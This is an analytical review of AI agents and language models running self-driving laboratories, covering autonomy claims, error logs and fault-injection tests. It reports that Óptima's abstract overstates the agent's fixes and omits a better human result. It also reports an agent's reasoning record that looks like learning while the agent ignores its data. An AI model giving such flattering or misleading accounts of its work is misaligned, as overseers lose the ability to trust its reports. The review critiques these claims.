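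With the operator's approval, Óptima lowered the ethanol limit to 50% and carried the 13 valid observations over to a new campaign. This removed the false point but left the rule that had created it. Two later mixtures, with 30 to 36% ethanol, were feasible and close to the best found so far, but RAISE returned no angle for either, so the program entered 180° for both. If one mixture measures 70° and a close neighbor is recorded as 180°, a smooth model will predict about 125° halfway between them, and the search will move elsewhere.

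By replacing the platform's correct report of a missing measurement with a number, the program had turned an exception into a silent failure.

The experimentalist traced the two missing angles to the backlight, which had shifted slightly relative to the droplet, so the software could no longer find the droplet's outline. Nobody told Óptima this during the campaign, but when it reviewed the results, it identified the 180° rule as a problem and proposed treating a failed measurement as missing data. The new program would retry the same mixture up to twice and, if it still had no angle, leave the optimizer's data unchanged. Óptima also proposed restarting from all 18 distinct valid observations so that no experiment had to be repeated, and the operator approved.

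### What the agent corrected

The abstract of *La Agente Óptima* states that the agent "identified and corrected a mid-run measurement failure," which is a generous description. The measurements failed because a light had moved, and a person worked that out. Óptima found a bad rule in a program that its own specialist had written. That diagnosis was useful, and a tired researcher could easily have missed the error, but the fix corrected the record-keeping, not the fault in the camera measurements.

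The next five optimization runs finished without a failed measurement, but this doesn't show that the agent had solved the measurement problem. The retry rule was never used because nothing failed, and a change in how failures are recorded could not have helped the software find a droplet's outline.

The developers conclude that agents need access to sensor data and the platform's state so that they can tell a strange mixture from a change in its surroundings. That seems right, though in this case a one-line message from the experimentalist would also have been enough.

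With the improved data, the best angle reached 68.1°. Time was running out, and the operator allowed one more experiment. Óptima chose the maximum ethanol with the best SDS level seen so far, and got 67.8°. The upper limit of the target window was 66°, so the campaign had come about two-thirds of the way to it. Óptima concluded that 65° was probably out of reach with these two ingredients and recommended repeat measurements and a different formulation. The abstract describes this inference as correct. It is plausible, because the best mixture lay at the edge of the possible range, but a single measurement there can't confirm it.

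Óptima's handling of failures also varied between campaigns. In a computational search for laser molecules, it excluded failed evaluations from the optimizer's data from the start and patched a configuration error without help. Óptima writes new code for each task, so a good rule in one campaign may not appear in the next. It keeps notes on lessons from earlier programs, which may reduce the problem.

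### Five days of flow chemistry

The second platform, RoboChem-Flex, pumps reactants through a lit reactor and analyzes what comes out. Óptima used it to optimize a reaction that attaches a trifluoromethyl group (one carbon and three fluorine atoms) to a molecule. Óptima began with six varied experiments, the best of which yielded 30.0%. Fourteen more, aimed at both a high yield and low use of reagents and light, reached 48.5%. The operator then asked for yield alone, and three further experiments brought it to 58.8%. Óptima left three other runs, spoiled by analytical failures, out of the 23 valid experiments.

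A result entered the model only if the platform had marked the analysis as passed and the yield was a finite number. This rule excludes failures that the analysis software recognizes, but it can't distinguish a reaction that made no product from one whose product signal the software missed. The first experiment was ambiguous in this way, because the analysis passed and the yield was exactly zero.

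The operator asked Óptima to investigate. It found the raw data from the nuclear magnetic resonance instrument, which detects fluorine atoms and places their signals on a scale that reflects the atoms' surroundings. The product's signal should have appeared within 3 units of −58. Óptima estimated the noise level, confirmed that the instrument had completed all 32 planned scans, and found only baseline in that region. A strong signal at −76.5, possibly from a by-product of the fluorine-containing reactant, showed that the instrument had detected fluorine. The zero was therefore a valid negative result and stayed in the data.

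This is stronger evidence of diagnosis than the contact-angle episode, because the agent had the raw measurement and used it to rule out an alternative, although a person still had to ask the question.

Óptima's two platforms had different rules for retrying, stopping and waiting:

| Event | Response | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE returns no contact angle | Repeat the same mixture | Two retries, then leave the result out |
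| A flow-chemistry device disconnects or a sensor times out | Rebuild the platform and restart the campaign | A restart budget that survives a server reboot |
| Configuration error, impossible recipe or programming fault | No automatic restart | None needed |
| Flow chemistry gives zero yield or no peak | Flag the run and continue | Halt after five in a row |
| Someone loads vials for a flow campaign | Wait for a technician to certify the layout | No chemistry before sign-off |

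The halt after five consecutive empty results is meant to distinguish a broken instrument from unproductive chemistry. Its reliability depends on how often the chemistry itself gives zero yield. Only two experiments in Óptima's campaign gave zero yield, so five in a row would have been very suspicious. An earlier human-directed campaign on the same platform and reaction had 27 zeros in 50 experiments. If these had occurred at random, a run of five would have come up about once every 45 experiments even with a working instrument. The rule is also slow, because results arrived roughly hourly and a fault could waste five experiments before the campaign stopped.

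The technician's sign-off covers a fault that none of the other rules would catch. The software has a record of which reagent should be in each position but can't detect whether it is there. If someone swapped two vials, every command would succeed and the results would go into the record under the wrong names. The technician has to log in locally to certify the layout, so the agent can't give the approval itself.

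The time log suggests less autonomy than the phrase "five-day campaign" might imply. The platform was busy for 34 of the campaign's 128 hours. Much of the remaining time was nights and a stop of almost two days to prepare hardware, although the developers also describe campaigns running unattended overnight. The operator took 69 turns in the conversation, or three for every valid experiment. The model calls cost $109.55, which was more than the chemistry cost.

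The abstract also compares Óptima's campaign with the human-directed one and reports that Óptima's cost less, used less starting material and found a more mass-efficient operating point. It doesn't mention that the human-directed campaign reached a higher yield, 70.9%. Even when the developers cut that campaign off once its spending on consumables matched Óptima's, it had reached 63.9%. Óptima's campaign was 13% cheaper, mainly because it stopped after 23 experiments instead of 50. Each approach was tested in only one campaign, and most of Óptima's experiments had an objective besides yield, so the comparison is weak evidence of which approach is generally better.

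### Reasoning errors that raised no alarm

Óptima leaves most choices to a statistical optimizer. *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment* (2026), by Yeow, Xiao and colleagues at the University of Liverpool, tests a language model that makes all the choices. GPT-5.1 and a team of chemists looked for mixtures that produce hydrogen under light. They could combine up to ten of 25 ingredients, and a mobile robot carried the samples between stations in batches of 16.

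The model planned the first 23 batches. The campaign then split, and the chemists and the model each planned ten more batches, or 160 experiments, from the same starting data. The model did this twice. The Liverpool group then made each side's best mixture 15 more times:

| Planner | Average hydrogen production (µmol per hour) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 126 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1, first run | 117 | 17 |
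| GPT-5.1, second run | 103 | 15 |

The chemists' mixture was clearly better than the one from the model's second run. Its lead over the mixture from the first run is small compared with the scatter and could be due to chance. *La Agente Óptima* reports that the chemists spent 34.7 person-hours thinking about their batches, while the model used about one hour of computation.

The most useful part of the Liverpool study for error handling is its log of the model's mistakes. Yeow and colleagues list three major ones, which affected later experiments. The model made the first before any experiment had run. It had read that the platinum in such a catalyst should be at least 15% by weight, and it counted the whole mass of a platinum compound as platinum. Platinum makes up only about 40% of the compound, so a mixture meant to contain 15% platinum would contain roughly 6%. The group restarted the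 model from the beginning 20 times, and it made the same mistake in most of the runs where it attempted the calculation.

In batch 15, the model reported that small changes in the amount of SDS made little difference, although halving the SDS had cut hydrogen production almost in half in its own data. It didn't correct this until batch 19. In batch 29, it went back to using 0.5 ml of platinum solution, although the best amount had changed to 1.25 ml when the experiments became shorter. This error affected every remaining batch. The group attributes it to the model's limited memory for long conversations combined with a failure of its data-analysis tool. When the group reran the last four batches with a new prompt, the model made the same error in two of them.

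None of these errors stopped the robot, which even ran batch 13, an exact copy of batch 12. The mixtures were valid and the measurements were real, so a check on commands or equipment would have passed everything. Chemists found the errors by reading the logs.

The model also lacked information that the people had. At high hydrogen levels, the gas detector saturated and its peaks began to split. This was visible in the chromatogram, but the model received only the area of each peak. Sample 142 shows a split peak, and the first 20 batches (320 experiments) ran under the conditions that caused it. The recorded hydrogen for the best mixtures may therefore have been too low. People cut the illumination time from 60 minutes to 15 and told the model why.

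The chemists withheld another observation from the model during the comparison, so as not to help one side. Adding SDS visibly changed the liquid, because catalyst particles mostly around 43 nanometers across clumped together into ones of about 8 micrometers. The chemists later followed this up by testing two similar detergents, and one of them gave 108 µmol per hour, compared with 93 for SDS.

### GPT-5 and a cloud laboratory

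A much larger campaign had a far lower reported error rate. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (2026), Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a laboratory that the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks operates remotely in Boston. They aimed to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the extracted contents of cells rather than living cells. Over six months and six rounds, GPT-5 designed 480 plates containing 29,527 different mixtures. Elsewhere the paper gives totals of more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures, which are the figures the press mostly used.

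The best mixture produced a fluorescent test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 calculated from an earlier group's published results. The amount of protein per liter rose by 27%.

Smith and colleagues report that only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 changed the volume of a required buffer to make room for other ingredients, which made the total volume too large. In the other, a mistake in converting nanoliters to microliters left only glucose and ribose in every well, and the plate made no protein. The team noticed both errors only after the laboratory had run the plates, and added a check to prevent the first from recurring.

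The impressive 0.4% error rate covers only designs that passed a software filter. The software checked every plate for layout, controls, available ingredients and permitted volumes before the laboratory accepted it. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail. The rate therefore reflects the combined performance of the model and the filter. It also excludes the kind of mistake that was common in the Liverpool log, since a poor scientific reason for a valid plate wouldn't count as a flaw.

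In the first round of this campaign, GPT-5 noted from the data that identical mixtures on the same plate differed by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff diagnosed the problem and corrected it at the bench. They diluted some stock solutions so that the dispenser could handle them more accurately, and changed others so that solids wouldn't form. The typical variation then fell to 17%.

People did a good deal more in the campaign than R&D World's phrase "minimal human intervention" suggests. The paper says that they mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials, but its methods and results show that Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the instrument protocols. After the third round, they introduced a different DNA template and a better way of preparing the cell extract. For the fourth round, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed measurements and the earlier group's paper.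 Performance jumped in that round, but nobody can say how much each change contributed.

The reported 40% cost reduction also depends on choices that GPT-5 apparently didn't make. Based on the published figures, a liter of the best mixture cost about $1,280, compared with $1,676 for the earlier one. Most of that saving came from using less cell extract and DNA, which the laboratory's protocol dispensed in fixed amounts. Higher protein output accounts for roughly half of the 40% reduction, and the improved extract and DNA may have contributed to that output too. Running the earlier group's recipe with the new materials would have helped to separate these effects.

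Finally, the $422 figure that made the news comes from reactions that people ran by hand in small tubes, rather than from the laboratory that GPT-5 controlled. The tubes let in more oxygen than the laboratory's automated plates, and the same mixture made 3.04 grams of protein per liter in the tubes but 0.29 in the plates. The comparison with the earlier group is fair in this respect, since its result also came from tubes.

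Some teams now mark human help in the session record. In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, sjastrzebski, who led the company molecule.one's side of a later chemistry project with GPT-5.4, reports that the project's published reasoning record shows when and how chemists guided the system. The record is abridged, so it may not show every intervention, but it is more informative than a general statement about autonomy.

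### When shuffled results make no difference

A session record can also make an agent look more responsive to experimental results than it is. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) tested whether language models use those results at all when choosing the next experiment.

Gupta and colleagues used BioDiscoveryAgent, a system in which a model picks genes to switch off in human cells and looks for those with a large effect, called hits. It chose 128 genes in each of five rounds. No laboratory was involved, because the program could look up results from earlier studies that had measured more than 18,000 genes. In one version, the model received the true results after each round. In the other, the researchers shuffled the results so that each gene came with another gene's outcome. Shuffling kept the overall spread of values the same but removed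 any information about which genes mattered.

These are the average numbers of hits over five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Dataset | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| IFNG | 78.8 | 79.4 |
| Carnevale | 43.8 | 42.0 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 | 33.8 |
| Sanchez Down | 51.8 | 57.6 |

The model did no better with real data, but it did do better than chance. Picking 640 genes at random would have found about 23 of the 654 hits in the first dataset, and the model found more than twice as many. It evidently kept choosing genes based on what it had learned about them in training, whatever the results were. Two small open models showed the same pattern.

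An agent like this wouldn't detect a faulty instrument, because it would carry on in much the same way with any readings. Its written record might not reveal the problem either, because the system's response format includes a reflection and a research plan along with the model's choices, which would look like learning to a reader. In the contact-angle campaign, by contrast, the false 180° did harm because Óptima's optimizer responded to its data. The Toronto group cites the shuffling test as a reason to combine a language model with a separate optimizer.

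Gupta and colleagues also report that standard statistical methods consistently did better than the agents. In the gene tests with the small Llama model, at least one of two such methods did better than the agent on four of the five datasets, and the agent was slightly ahead on the fifth. The better method varied between datasets, so choosing the right one in advance would have been a separate problem.

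Other work is more favorable to language models. Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, found that models working alone did best when they received one result at a time, and consider this a viable strategy for some tasks. Gupta's agents received results 128 at a time and had only four chances to learn from them before the final round. They were also older than the models in the 2026 campaigns.

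The Liverpool restarts suggest that a newer model does respond to its history. When Yeow and colleagues started GPT-5.1 with no records 20 times, only 2 of its 320 proposals used the combination of ingredients that later proved best in the first phase. When they restarted it 20 times with the records of 23 batches, 194 of 320 did. But those records contained many mixtures of that kind, so the model might have been copying the most common mixtures instead of the ones that had worked. Shuffling the hydrogen readings in the records and restarting the model again would distinguish between these explanations without using any chemicals.

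## Exception rates and human work in operating records

A session record usually covers one campaign, which is too short to measure how often the equipment stops. Measuring that requires counting faults over months of ordinary work. The developers of the A-Lab and of the University of Liverpool's mobile robot chemist have published such counts. Both groups also describe what people did to keep the machines running, so readers can compare claims of autonomy with the logs.

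### What the A-Lab's 3.9% counts

Szymanski and colleagues report in their supplementary notes that the A-Lab processed 2,455 samples over a year and a half, with an average exception rate of about 3.9%. About 89% of the exceptions were mechanical, such as a robot arm failing to pick up or place an object. The rest were communication faults, such as failing to fetch data from the diffractometer. The rate generally fell over time, which the team attributes to a better understanding of how the equipment fails.

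It is unclear from the notes whether the 3.9% refers to samples or to tasks. A typical sample goes through five tasks: powder dosing, heating, powder retrieval (grinding the heated sample and collecting it), diffraction and final storage. If each task failed independently 3.9% of the time, 0.961⁵, or about 82%, of samples would get through without help, and about 18 in 100 would need attention. If 3.9% were the share of samples with an exception, only about 4 in 100 would need attention.

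The 3.9% is probably a rate per task. *AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024) describes the A-Lab's control software and gives exception rates for each kind of task over a similar period. Its figures imply about 244 exceptions in powder retrieval and diffraction alone, on roughly 2,700 samples. That is about 9 exceptions per 100 samples, already well above 3.9%.

### How AlabOS pauses a task and calls a person

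AlabOS runs each task as a separate process. Before a heating task can move any crucibles, it has to reserve a furnace, the places inside it and the robot arm. The software rejects commands to a device from any task that hasn't reserved it. This separation lets the furnaces keep running while someone deals with a jam at the diffractometer.

When a command fails, the task process receives an error. If the developers anticipated that error, their routine either retries the step or sends a notification and waits. The notification contains an instruction and a list of options. It appears on a browser dashboard, and the laboratory can also send it by email or Slack. If the arm failed to pick up a crucible, for example, the options might be to try again or give up on the sample. The operator fixes the problem and selects an option, and the program continues accordingly. The developers want people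 who know little about the laboratory to understand these messages, so that its users can share the maintenance work.

Fei and colleagues call an exception recoverable if an error-handling routine catches it. An unrecoverable exception ends the whole task, and operators then remove or replace the affected samples, reset the devices and restart the remaining work. Some problems have no written procedure. For example, the A-Lab lost about 0.5% of its samples, or roughly 12 of 2,455, to broken crucibles, and each time a person had to remove the sample and record in the software that it was gone.

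The rates for the A-Lab's automated tasks vary widely:

| Task | Most samples per run | Runs | Runs with an exception | Exceptions after which the task continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powder dosing | 16 | 333 | 1.20% | 0% |
| Heating in a box furnace | 8 | 403 | 4.96% | 15% |
| Heating under a controlled gas flow | 4 | 27 | 22.22% | 67% |
| Powder retrieval | 1 | 2,818 | 4.19% | 76% |
| Diffraction | 1 | 2,658 | 4.74% | 75% |
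| Final storage | 1 | 2,574 | 0.12% | 67% |

Heating under a gas flow has the highest exception rate, but that rate is based on only six exceptions in 27 runs. About 86% of samples would finish without an exception if each of the five usual tasks had its own recorded rate instead of a uniform 3.9%.

Failures in the box furnaces were less common but could do more damage. About 17 exceptions ended a heating task, compared with about 60 in powder retrieval and diffraction combined. But a full furnace holds eight samples, so the 17 failures could have affected as many as 136. Fei and colleagues say that heating and dosing recovered less often because they had fewer handling routines. Some faults came from worn-out hardware and others from communication problems that earlier testing had missed. More routines should help with the communication problems, but people will still have to replace the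 worn parts.

The A-Lab's recovery rate for powder-retrieval faults was 76%, but a person probably took part in most of the recoveries. Fei and colleagues link the higher recovery rates to handling routines that request input from a user. They count only these routines, 15 for powder retrieval and 11 for diffraction. Neither paper separates recoveries that involved a person from automatic retries or reports how long the repairs took.

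At these average rates, the 353 samples of the 17-day campaign would have produced about 34 exceptions, or two a day. Szymanski and colleagues don't report the actual number, which may have been higher because the campaign came early in the A-Lab's life, when exceptions were more common.

### Work that continues when nothing breaks

The A-Lab also needs people when every machine is working. Szymanski and colleagues describe workers loading plastic vials, crucibles, mixing balls and bottles that each hold 50 to 100 grams of powder before a campaign. Each sample uses one crucible, ten small zirconia balls and two vials, one for mixing and one for collecting the heated powder. If the laboratory reused nothing, 353 samples would require 353 crucibles, about 700 vials and 3,530 balls.

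People also clean the diffractometer's sample holders by hand. AlabOS keeps count of the clean ones and notifies the operators when none are left. Operators can refill powders, or clear a hardware exception at one station, while the rest of the laboratory keeps working.

The final storage task is a notification to operators to put each finished sample in its assigned place. The A-Lab also has a manual heating task, in which people carry samples to furnaces outside the automated system to increase throughput. It ran 75 times without an exception. These two tasks, in which people do the physical work, have the lowest exception rates, but this may only be because the software cannot detect manual mistakes. If someone put a crucible in the wrong slot, AlabOS could keep tracking it under the wrong name.

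### The Liverpool robot's error log

Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020) say in *A mobile robotic chemist* that the robot "operated autonomously over eight days" in its 688-experiment search for hydrogen-producing mixtures. Their supplementary information includes an unusually detailed record of errors from 2019, when the team was still developing the system. Eight cameras recorded the stations day and night. The team logged every error in a database and used the footage to work out what had happened when nobody was there.

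The system ran experiments on 50 of the first 61 days in this record and measured 3,180 samples. The robot was active for 32.6% of that running time and in error for 4.5%, or just over an hour a day. It spent most of the rest idle or charging. Dispensing liquids and crimping caps onto vials accounted for 60% of the error time, and the mobile robot for 17%.

By July 2019, the error rate had fallen to about one per 200 samples. The team had improved the software and how the robot positioned itself, and operators were checking more strictly for faulty supplies, such as misshapen vials. The lower error rate came partly from this extra human work before the run.

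Andrew Cooper, who led the project, told Chemistry World that the robot performed around 6,500 operations in the experiments. He said it took a year to go from several failures a day to running for several days. The 688 samples averaged about nine operations each, so a 0.5% error rate per sample corresponds to roughly one failure in 1,900 operations.

Even at that rate, an eight-day search would average three or four errors. If the errors were independent, the chance of having none would be 0.995⁶⁸⁸, or about 3%. Operators could clear many errors remotely by checking the cameras and restarting the system when it seemed safe. A remote restart is still an intervention, though it takes much less effort than a trip to the laboratory. Wu and colleagues have since tested repairs in which a person steers a robot arm remotely.

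The Liverpool figure of 0.5% is far lower than the A-Lab's, where about 14% of samples would have at least one exception. Much of that gap may come from what each group counted. The Liverpool figure covers one good month after months of improvements, while the A-Lab's covers its whole operating history. The A-Lab also handles sticky powders and brittle crucibles that have been in a furnace. Neither group defines a fault precisely enough to tell whether the other would have counted the same events.

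### Comparable figures are scarce

More recent papers often give the number of experiments without the number of stoppages. Brown and colleagues list ten materials platforms with their hardware, software and publication dates. They give experiment counts for some platforms, including more than 600 for a system that grows carbon nanotubes, but no error rates.

*Autonomous Synthesis of Nanoparticles with Target Scattering Patterns*, a 2026 paper, discloses more about the human work. It describes ScatterLab, a robotic system that makes nanoparticles and measures how they scatter X-rays. Five experimentalists monitored the system during four days at a synchrotron, a facility that produces intense X-rays. Three of them had never worked at one. Pumps sometimes failed to respond, for instance because the WiFi briefly dropped out. Some measurements began with bubbles in the sample tube or the sample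 misaligned with the beam. An operator watched the data continuously to catch such problems.

These are the most comparable figures:

| Platform | Length of run | Reported stoppages or faults | People's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool mobile robot, 2019 | 50 running days, 3,180 samples | In error 4.5% of the time | Restocking; resets on site or by remote control |
| A-Lab, over its first years | About 1.5 years, 2,455 samples | Exception rate of about 3.9%; 0.5% of samples lost to broken crucibles | Loading, cleaning, storage and repairs |
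| ScatterLab, 2026 | Four days | Occasional pump faults, bubbles and misaligned samples | Continuous monitoring by an operator |
| Óptima's flow-chemistry campaign, 2026 | 128 hours, 26 runs | Three runs spoiled by analytical failures | Loading vials, preparing hardware and directing the agent |

The units differ from row to row, so readers can't use the table to rank the platforms. A rate per task, a share of time and a count of spoiled runs would give three different numbers for the same laboratory.

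### Measuring how long a laboratory runs alone

The assisted and unassisted lifetimes that Volk and Abolhasani propose would be easier to compare. They ask developers to report a demonstrated and a theoretical figure for each lifetime. The theoretical figure might assume an unlimited supply of reagents, for example. They consider the average demonstrated lifetime over several trials more important than the longest run.

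Under this scheme, the A-Lab's 17 days are a demonstrated assisted lifetime. Its developers haven't published an unassisted lifetime. The Liverpool robot's storage stations hold enough vials for several days, which limits how long it could run alone. At full speed it processed about 100 samples a day, so a 0.5% error rate would mean an error about every two days. An error could easily end an unattended run before the vials ran out.

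Few groups seem to report these figures. Volk and Abolhasani surveyed 17 studies and found that few papers describe a system's capabilities beyond what one case study needs. They don't say how many of the studies reported a lifetime, but the only example they recommend for this measure is their own group's reactor, which processed 700 samples unassisted. They also found that 71% of the studies had no data on the precision of their automated experiments.

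Their survey appeared in early 2024, and later writers still ask for much the same information. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* recommends open reporting of errors and recoveries where people and robots work together. Chen and colleagues want shared datasets to include failures and costs as well as successes. They also say that self-driving laboratories fail more often because of physical problems, such as clogged dispensers and drifting instruments, than because of a slightly suboptimal optimizer. If so, a paper that compares optimizers but doesn't report stoppages omits the more important information.

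### "Minimal human intervention" in three roles

Szymanski and colleagues write that the A-Lab made its compounds "with minimal human intervention." *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* places the Liverpool robot at a level of autonomy that it defines by "minimal human input." People in these laboratories supply materials, repair equipment and make scientific decisions, and "minimal" describes some of this work more accurately than the rest.

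People regularly restocked materials in both laboratories. The Liverpool system sent the operator a text message when vials, liquids or solids ran low, or when it had no room left for finished samples. Such work takes little skill, can usually be scheduled, and is far less work than weighing and mixing hundreds of samples by hand. Calling it "minimal" is defensible if that means less labor per sample, but the laboratory would soon stop without it.

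The claim is weakest for repairs. Two exceptions a day, at unpredictable times, require someone who can respond at short notice and usually go to the machine. Most of the A-Lab's repairs followed written steps, so the person didn't need to be an expert. But the A-Lab couldn't do those steps itself, and a paused task would have stayed paused overnight if nobody came. Once the platform in *La Agente Óptima* has used up its automatic restarts, it explicitly requires someone to take responsibility for the state of the robot's work area before it gets more.

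The claim is fairly accurate for scientific decisions within a campaign. The A-Lab's software chose the recipes and the retries, and in Liverpool a search algorithm chose the mixtures. People made the larger choices beforehand. The A-Lab team narrowed a list of 146 air-stable candidates to 57 targets by checking which starting materials were readily available. The Liverpool chemists decided which ten variables the robot could change. People analyzed the A-Lab's diffraction patterns when the automated fit was poor, though the paper doesn't give the frequency. They also reground some failed samples by hand, outside the automated campaign.

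Agent-run campaigns can have the opposite pattern, in which an operator approves many of the scientific decisions but the equipment needs few repairs. Giving a campaign a single autonomy level would hide that difference. The hours people work in each role would be more informative, but neither the A-Lab team nor the Liverpool group reports them. Wang and colleagues similarly propose judging autonomy partly by the cost of interventions over a complete campaign.

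Leaving out this labor can exaggerate how much time a robot saves. The Liverpool group estimates that 1,000 experiments would take a researcher 500 days by hand but half a day with the robot. It says that after the initial setup, the experiment runs "independently, 24/7, without any user input." But the group also reports restocking and remote resets, which contradict this. If those jobs took an hour a day during the ten days that 1,000 experiments would take, the researcher's time would rise from half a day to about a day and three-quarters. The saving would still be large, but it would fall from a factor of 1,000 to just under 300.

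### Faults that never reach the log

An exception rate includes only faults that the software can detect. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a system for checking liquid-handling robots, points out that the damage from a silent failure grows as later experiments build on the bad data. None of the A-Lab's disputed identifications would have counted towards its 3.9%, because the diffractometer and the software had worked as designed.

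A low exception rate can mean that the equipment is reliable or that it has few sensors. The Liverpool robot's software checks whether the robot has placed an object correctly, but not whether it has picked one up, because the team had never seen the gripper fail. If the gripper did fail, the cameras might show it, but the software wouldn't register the fault directly. Adding a check could raise a laboratory's reported exception rate while making its results more trustworthy.

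Control samples can reveal some silent failures. The Liverpool group included two samples of a standard mixture in every batch of its search. Hydrogen production from these samples averaged 670 micromoles per gram of catalyst per hour, with a standard deviation of 61, or about 9% of the mean. These controls would probably reveal a lamp that had lost a third of its brightness, but they would not reveal a single bad transfer into another vial.

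Error logs also miss problems that people fix before they stop the robot. A person who straightens a rack before the robot reaches it prevents an exception and leaves no entry in the log. Brown and colleagues recommend recording video of every step, which would reveal this kind of help if someone reviewed the footage. Reported figures can also leave out downtime. The Liverpool robot's 4.5% is a share of the 50 days on which it ran experiments, and the group doesn't explain what happened on the other 11 days.

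## Tests with deliberately introduced faults

Operating logs can't provide a detection rate because they leave out the faults that nobody noticed. Researchers therefore introduce faults deliberately. If they spoil 36 transfers and a monitor flags 23 of them, its detection rate is 64%. Running good transfers as well gives a false-alarm rate, and counting how many spoiled runs return to working order gives a recovery rate.

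Xu and colleagues argue that a laboratory needs deliberately introduced faults, or an outside judgement of its results, to learn how often its automatic checks get a result wrong. In *Octopus Protocol*, Simeon, Wei and Fan (2026) describe an agent that connects hardware to AI systems and repairs the connection when it breaks. They acknowledge that they can't give a detection rate or a recovery time without introducing faults deliberately.

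Most published tests measure only one or two of the abilities needed: recognizing a fault, proposing a remedy and physically restoring the experiment.

### Bugs planted in protocols

*AEGIS* describes two checks for the Opentrons OT-2, the kind of liquid handler that Coscientist used. In the first, a language model reviews the protocol before the run, using the code, notes on the robot's commands and 22 rules that a biologist would apply. One rule requires a fresh pipette tip between a sample that contains DNA and a control that shouldn't. A protocol that breaks this rule runs without an error message and contaminates the control.

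The developers, at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago, assembled 24 protocols and planted one bug in each of 13. The five language models they tested each caught all 13 bugs. The other 11 protocols came from Opentrons and were meant to be correct, but two reused a pipette tip improperly. Three models each wrongly rejected one of the nine correct protocols, GPT-4o rejected two, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected three.

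When the developers withheld the rules, the models still found every planted bug, but GPT-4o also rejected 10 of the 11 protocols labeled correct. These false alarms are more informative than the perfect detection rate, which a checker that rejected everything would also achieve. The rules therefore helped mainly by reducing false alarms. A simple pattern-matching program with no language model missed five bugs, four of which could be detected only by following the code's logic.

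Thirteen bugs are too few to show that the checker rarely misses one. A checker that missed one bug in five would still catch all 13 about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). Each planted bug broke a rule that the models had been given, so the paper calls this a test of rule coverage and doesn't claim that the checker finds errors that no rule covers.

### Agents that correct their own protocols

*AutoLabs* tests the same stage of the work, but with errors that occur naturally. A group at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built agents that turn a chemist's request into a protocol for a commercial liquid handler. The group wrote a correct protocol for each of five experiments and compared the agents' versions with it. This comparison also gives a total error count, because it includes deviations the agents missed. The group tested 20 versions of the system and ran each ten times.

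Some versions had guided self-checks, a fixed series of questions about common mistakes, such as wrong units or missing delays. Others had unguided self-checks, in which a model reviewed the whole protocol for any mistake, up to five times. The guided checks mostly improved the sequence of steps, and the unguided ones mostly improved the amounts of chemicals. The group measured errors in the amounts as

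nRMSE = √(mean of (generated − correct)²) / (largest correct amount − smallest correct amount),

so a value of 0.03 means a typical error of about 3% of the range. Unguided checks reduced this error by 37% in the simplest version and by more than half in the others.

Part of that gain probably came from using a better model for the review. The unguided reviewer was always o3-mini, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, even when the less capable GPT-4o had written the protocol. Using o3-mini to write the protocol reduced the error by 75% with a single agent and 83% with several. For example, one request called for ethylene carbonate supplied as a 1% solution, and agents running on GPT-4o treated the solution as the pure chemical. Having each model review its own work would show how much the checking itself adds.

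A self-check can also make a correct protocol worse. Most versions that used o3-mini for only one agent had few or no unnecessary steps that added water, but the one with guided checks had more. *AutoLabs* reports the error that remained after checking, which reflects the mistakes the checks found and repaired as well as any they introduced.

Human review didn't catch every error either. A systems engineer who knew the equipment improved most of the protocols by working with the agent, but overlooked a missing stirring command in one experiment and stirring and capping settings on the wrong plates in another. On the easier experiments, three users without chemistry expertise got less accurate procedures than the system produced on its own. The study included only one expert, so it doesn't show how often other experts would miss such details.

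Some apparent errors were harmless. In one experiment, the agents added water and ammonia last, while the reference protocol added them first. The group considered both orders valid. When it changed the reference, the average correlation between the two sequences rose from 0.61 to 0.93. No robot carried out the scored protocols, so the test, like ChemCrow's validation loop, covers only the written procedure.

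### A camera on the pipette

The second check in *AEGIS* looks for physical faults during the run. The OT-2 has no sensor to detect whether liquid entered or left the tip, so the developers pointed a webcam at the robot. For each transfer, the software crops four images of the tip, one each as it draws up liquid, moves, dispenses and leaves the well.

The software learned from 26 normal transfers how these images usually vary. It compresses the 9,216 pixel values of a new transfer into 15 numbers and then rebuilds the images from them. The anomaly score is the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt pixels, which is higher when liquid is stuck in the tip than in a normal transfer.

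The developers tested this score on plates that it hadn't learned from:

| Planted fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Only 25% of the liquid dispensed | 3 of 3 |
| 50% dispensed | 2 of 3 |
| 75% dispensed | 1 of 3 |
| Other partial dispenses | 11 of 15 |
| Nothing dispensed | 5 of 6 |
| Air bubble | 1 of 6 |
| All faults | 23 of 36 |

The score also flagged 6 of the 10 normal transfers. It therefore raised an alarm on 64% of the bad transfers and 60% of the good ones, which makes the alarm almost useless at this setting. The paper's summary figures include a precision of 79%, meaning that about four in five alarms were correct. This is misleading because 36 of the 46 transfers were faulty, so a monitor that flagged all 46 would have been right 78% of the time.

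The underlying score is still useful, since it ranks a faulty transfer as more suspicious than a normal one about 80% of the time. The weak point is probably the threshold, which the software set from a single normal transfer on each plate. Ten normal transfers are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere between 30% and 80%.

In live use, the score can't stop the robot by itself. It picks out suspicious transfers, and a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) decides whether to pause. The developers planted one fault per run and repeated each condition five times. They also tried sending every transfer to the model:

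| Planted fault | Liquid | Score picks transfers for the model | Model sees every transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dispense | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
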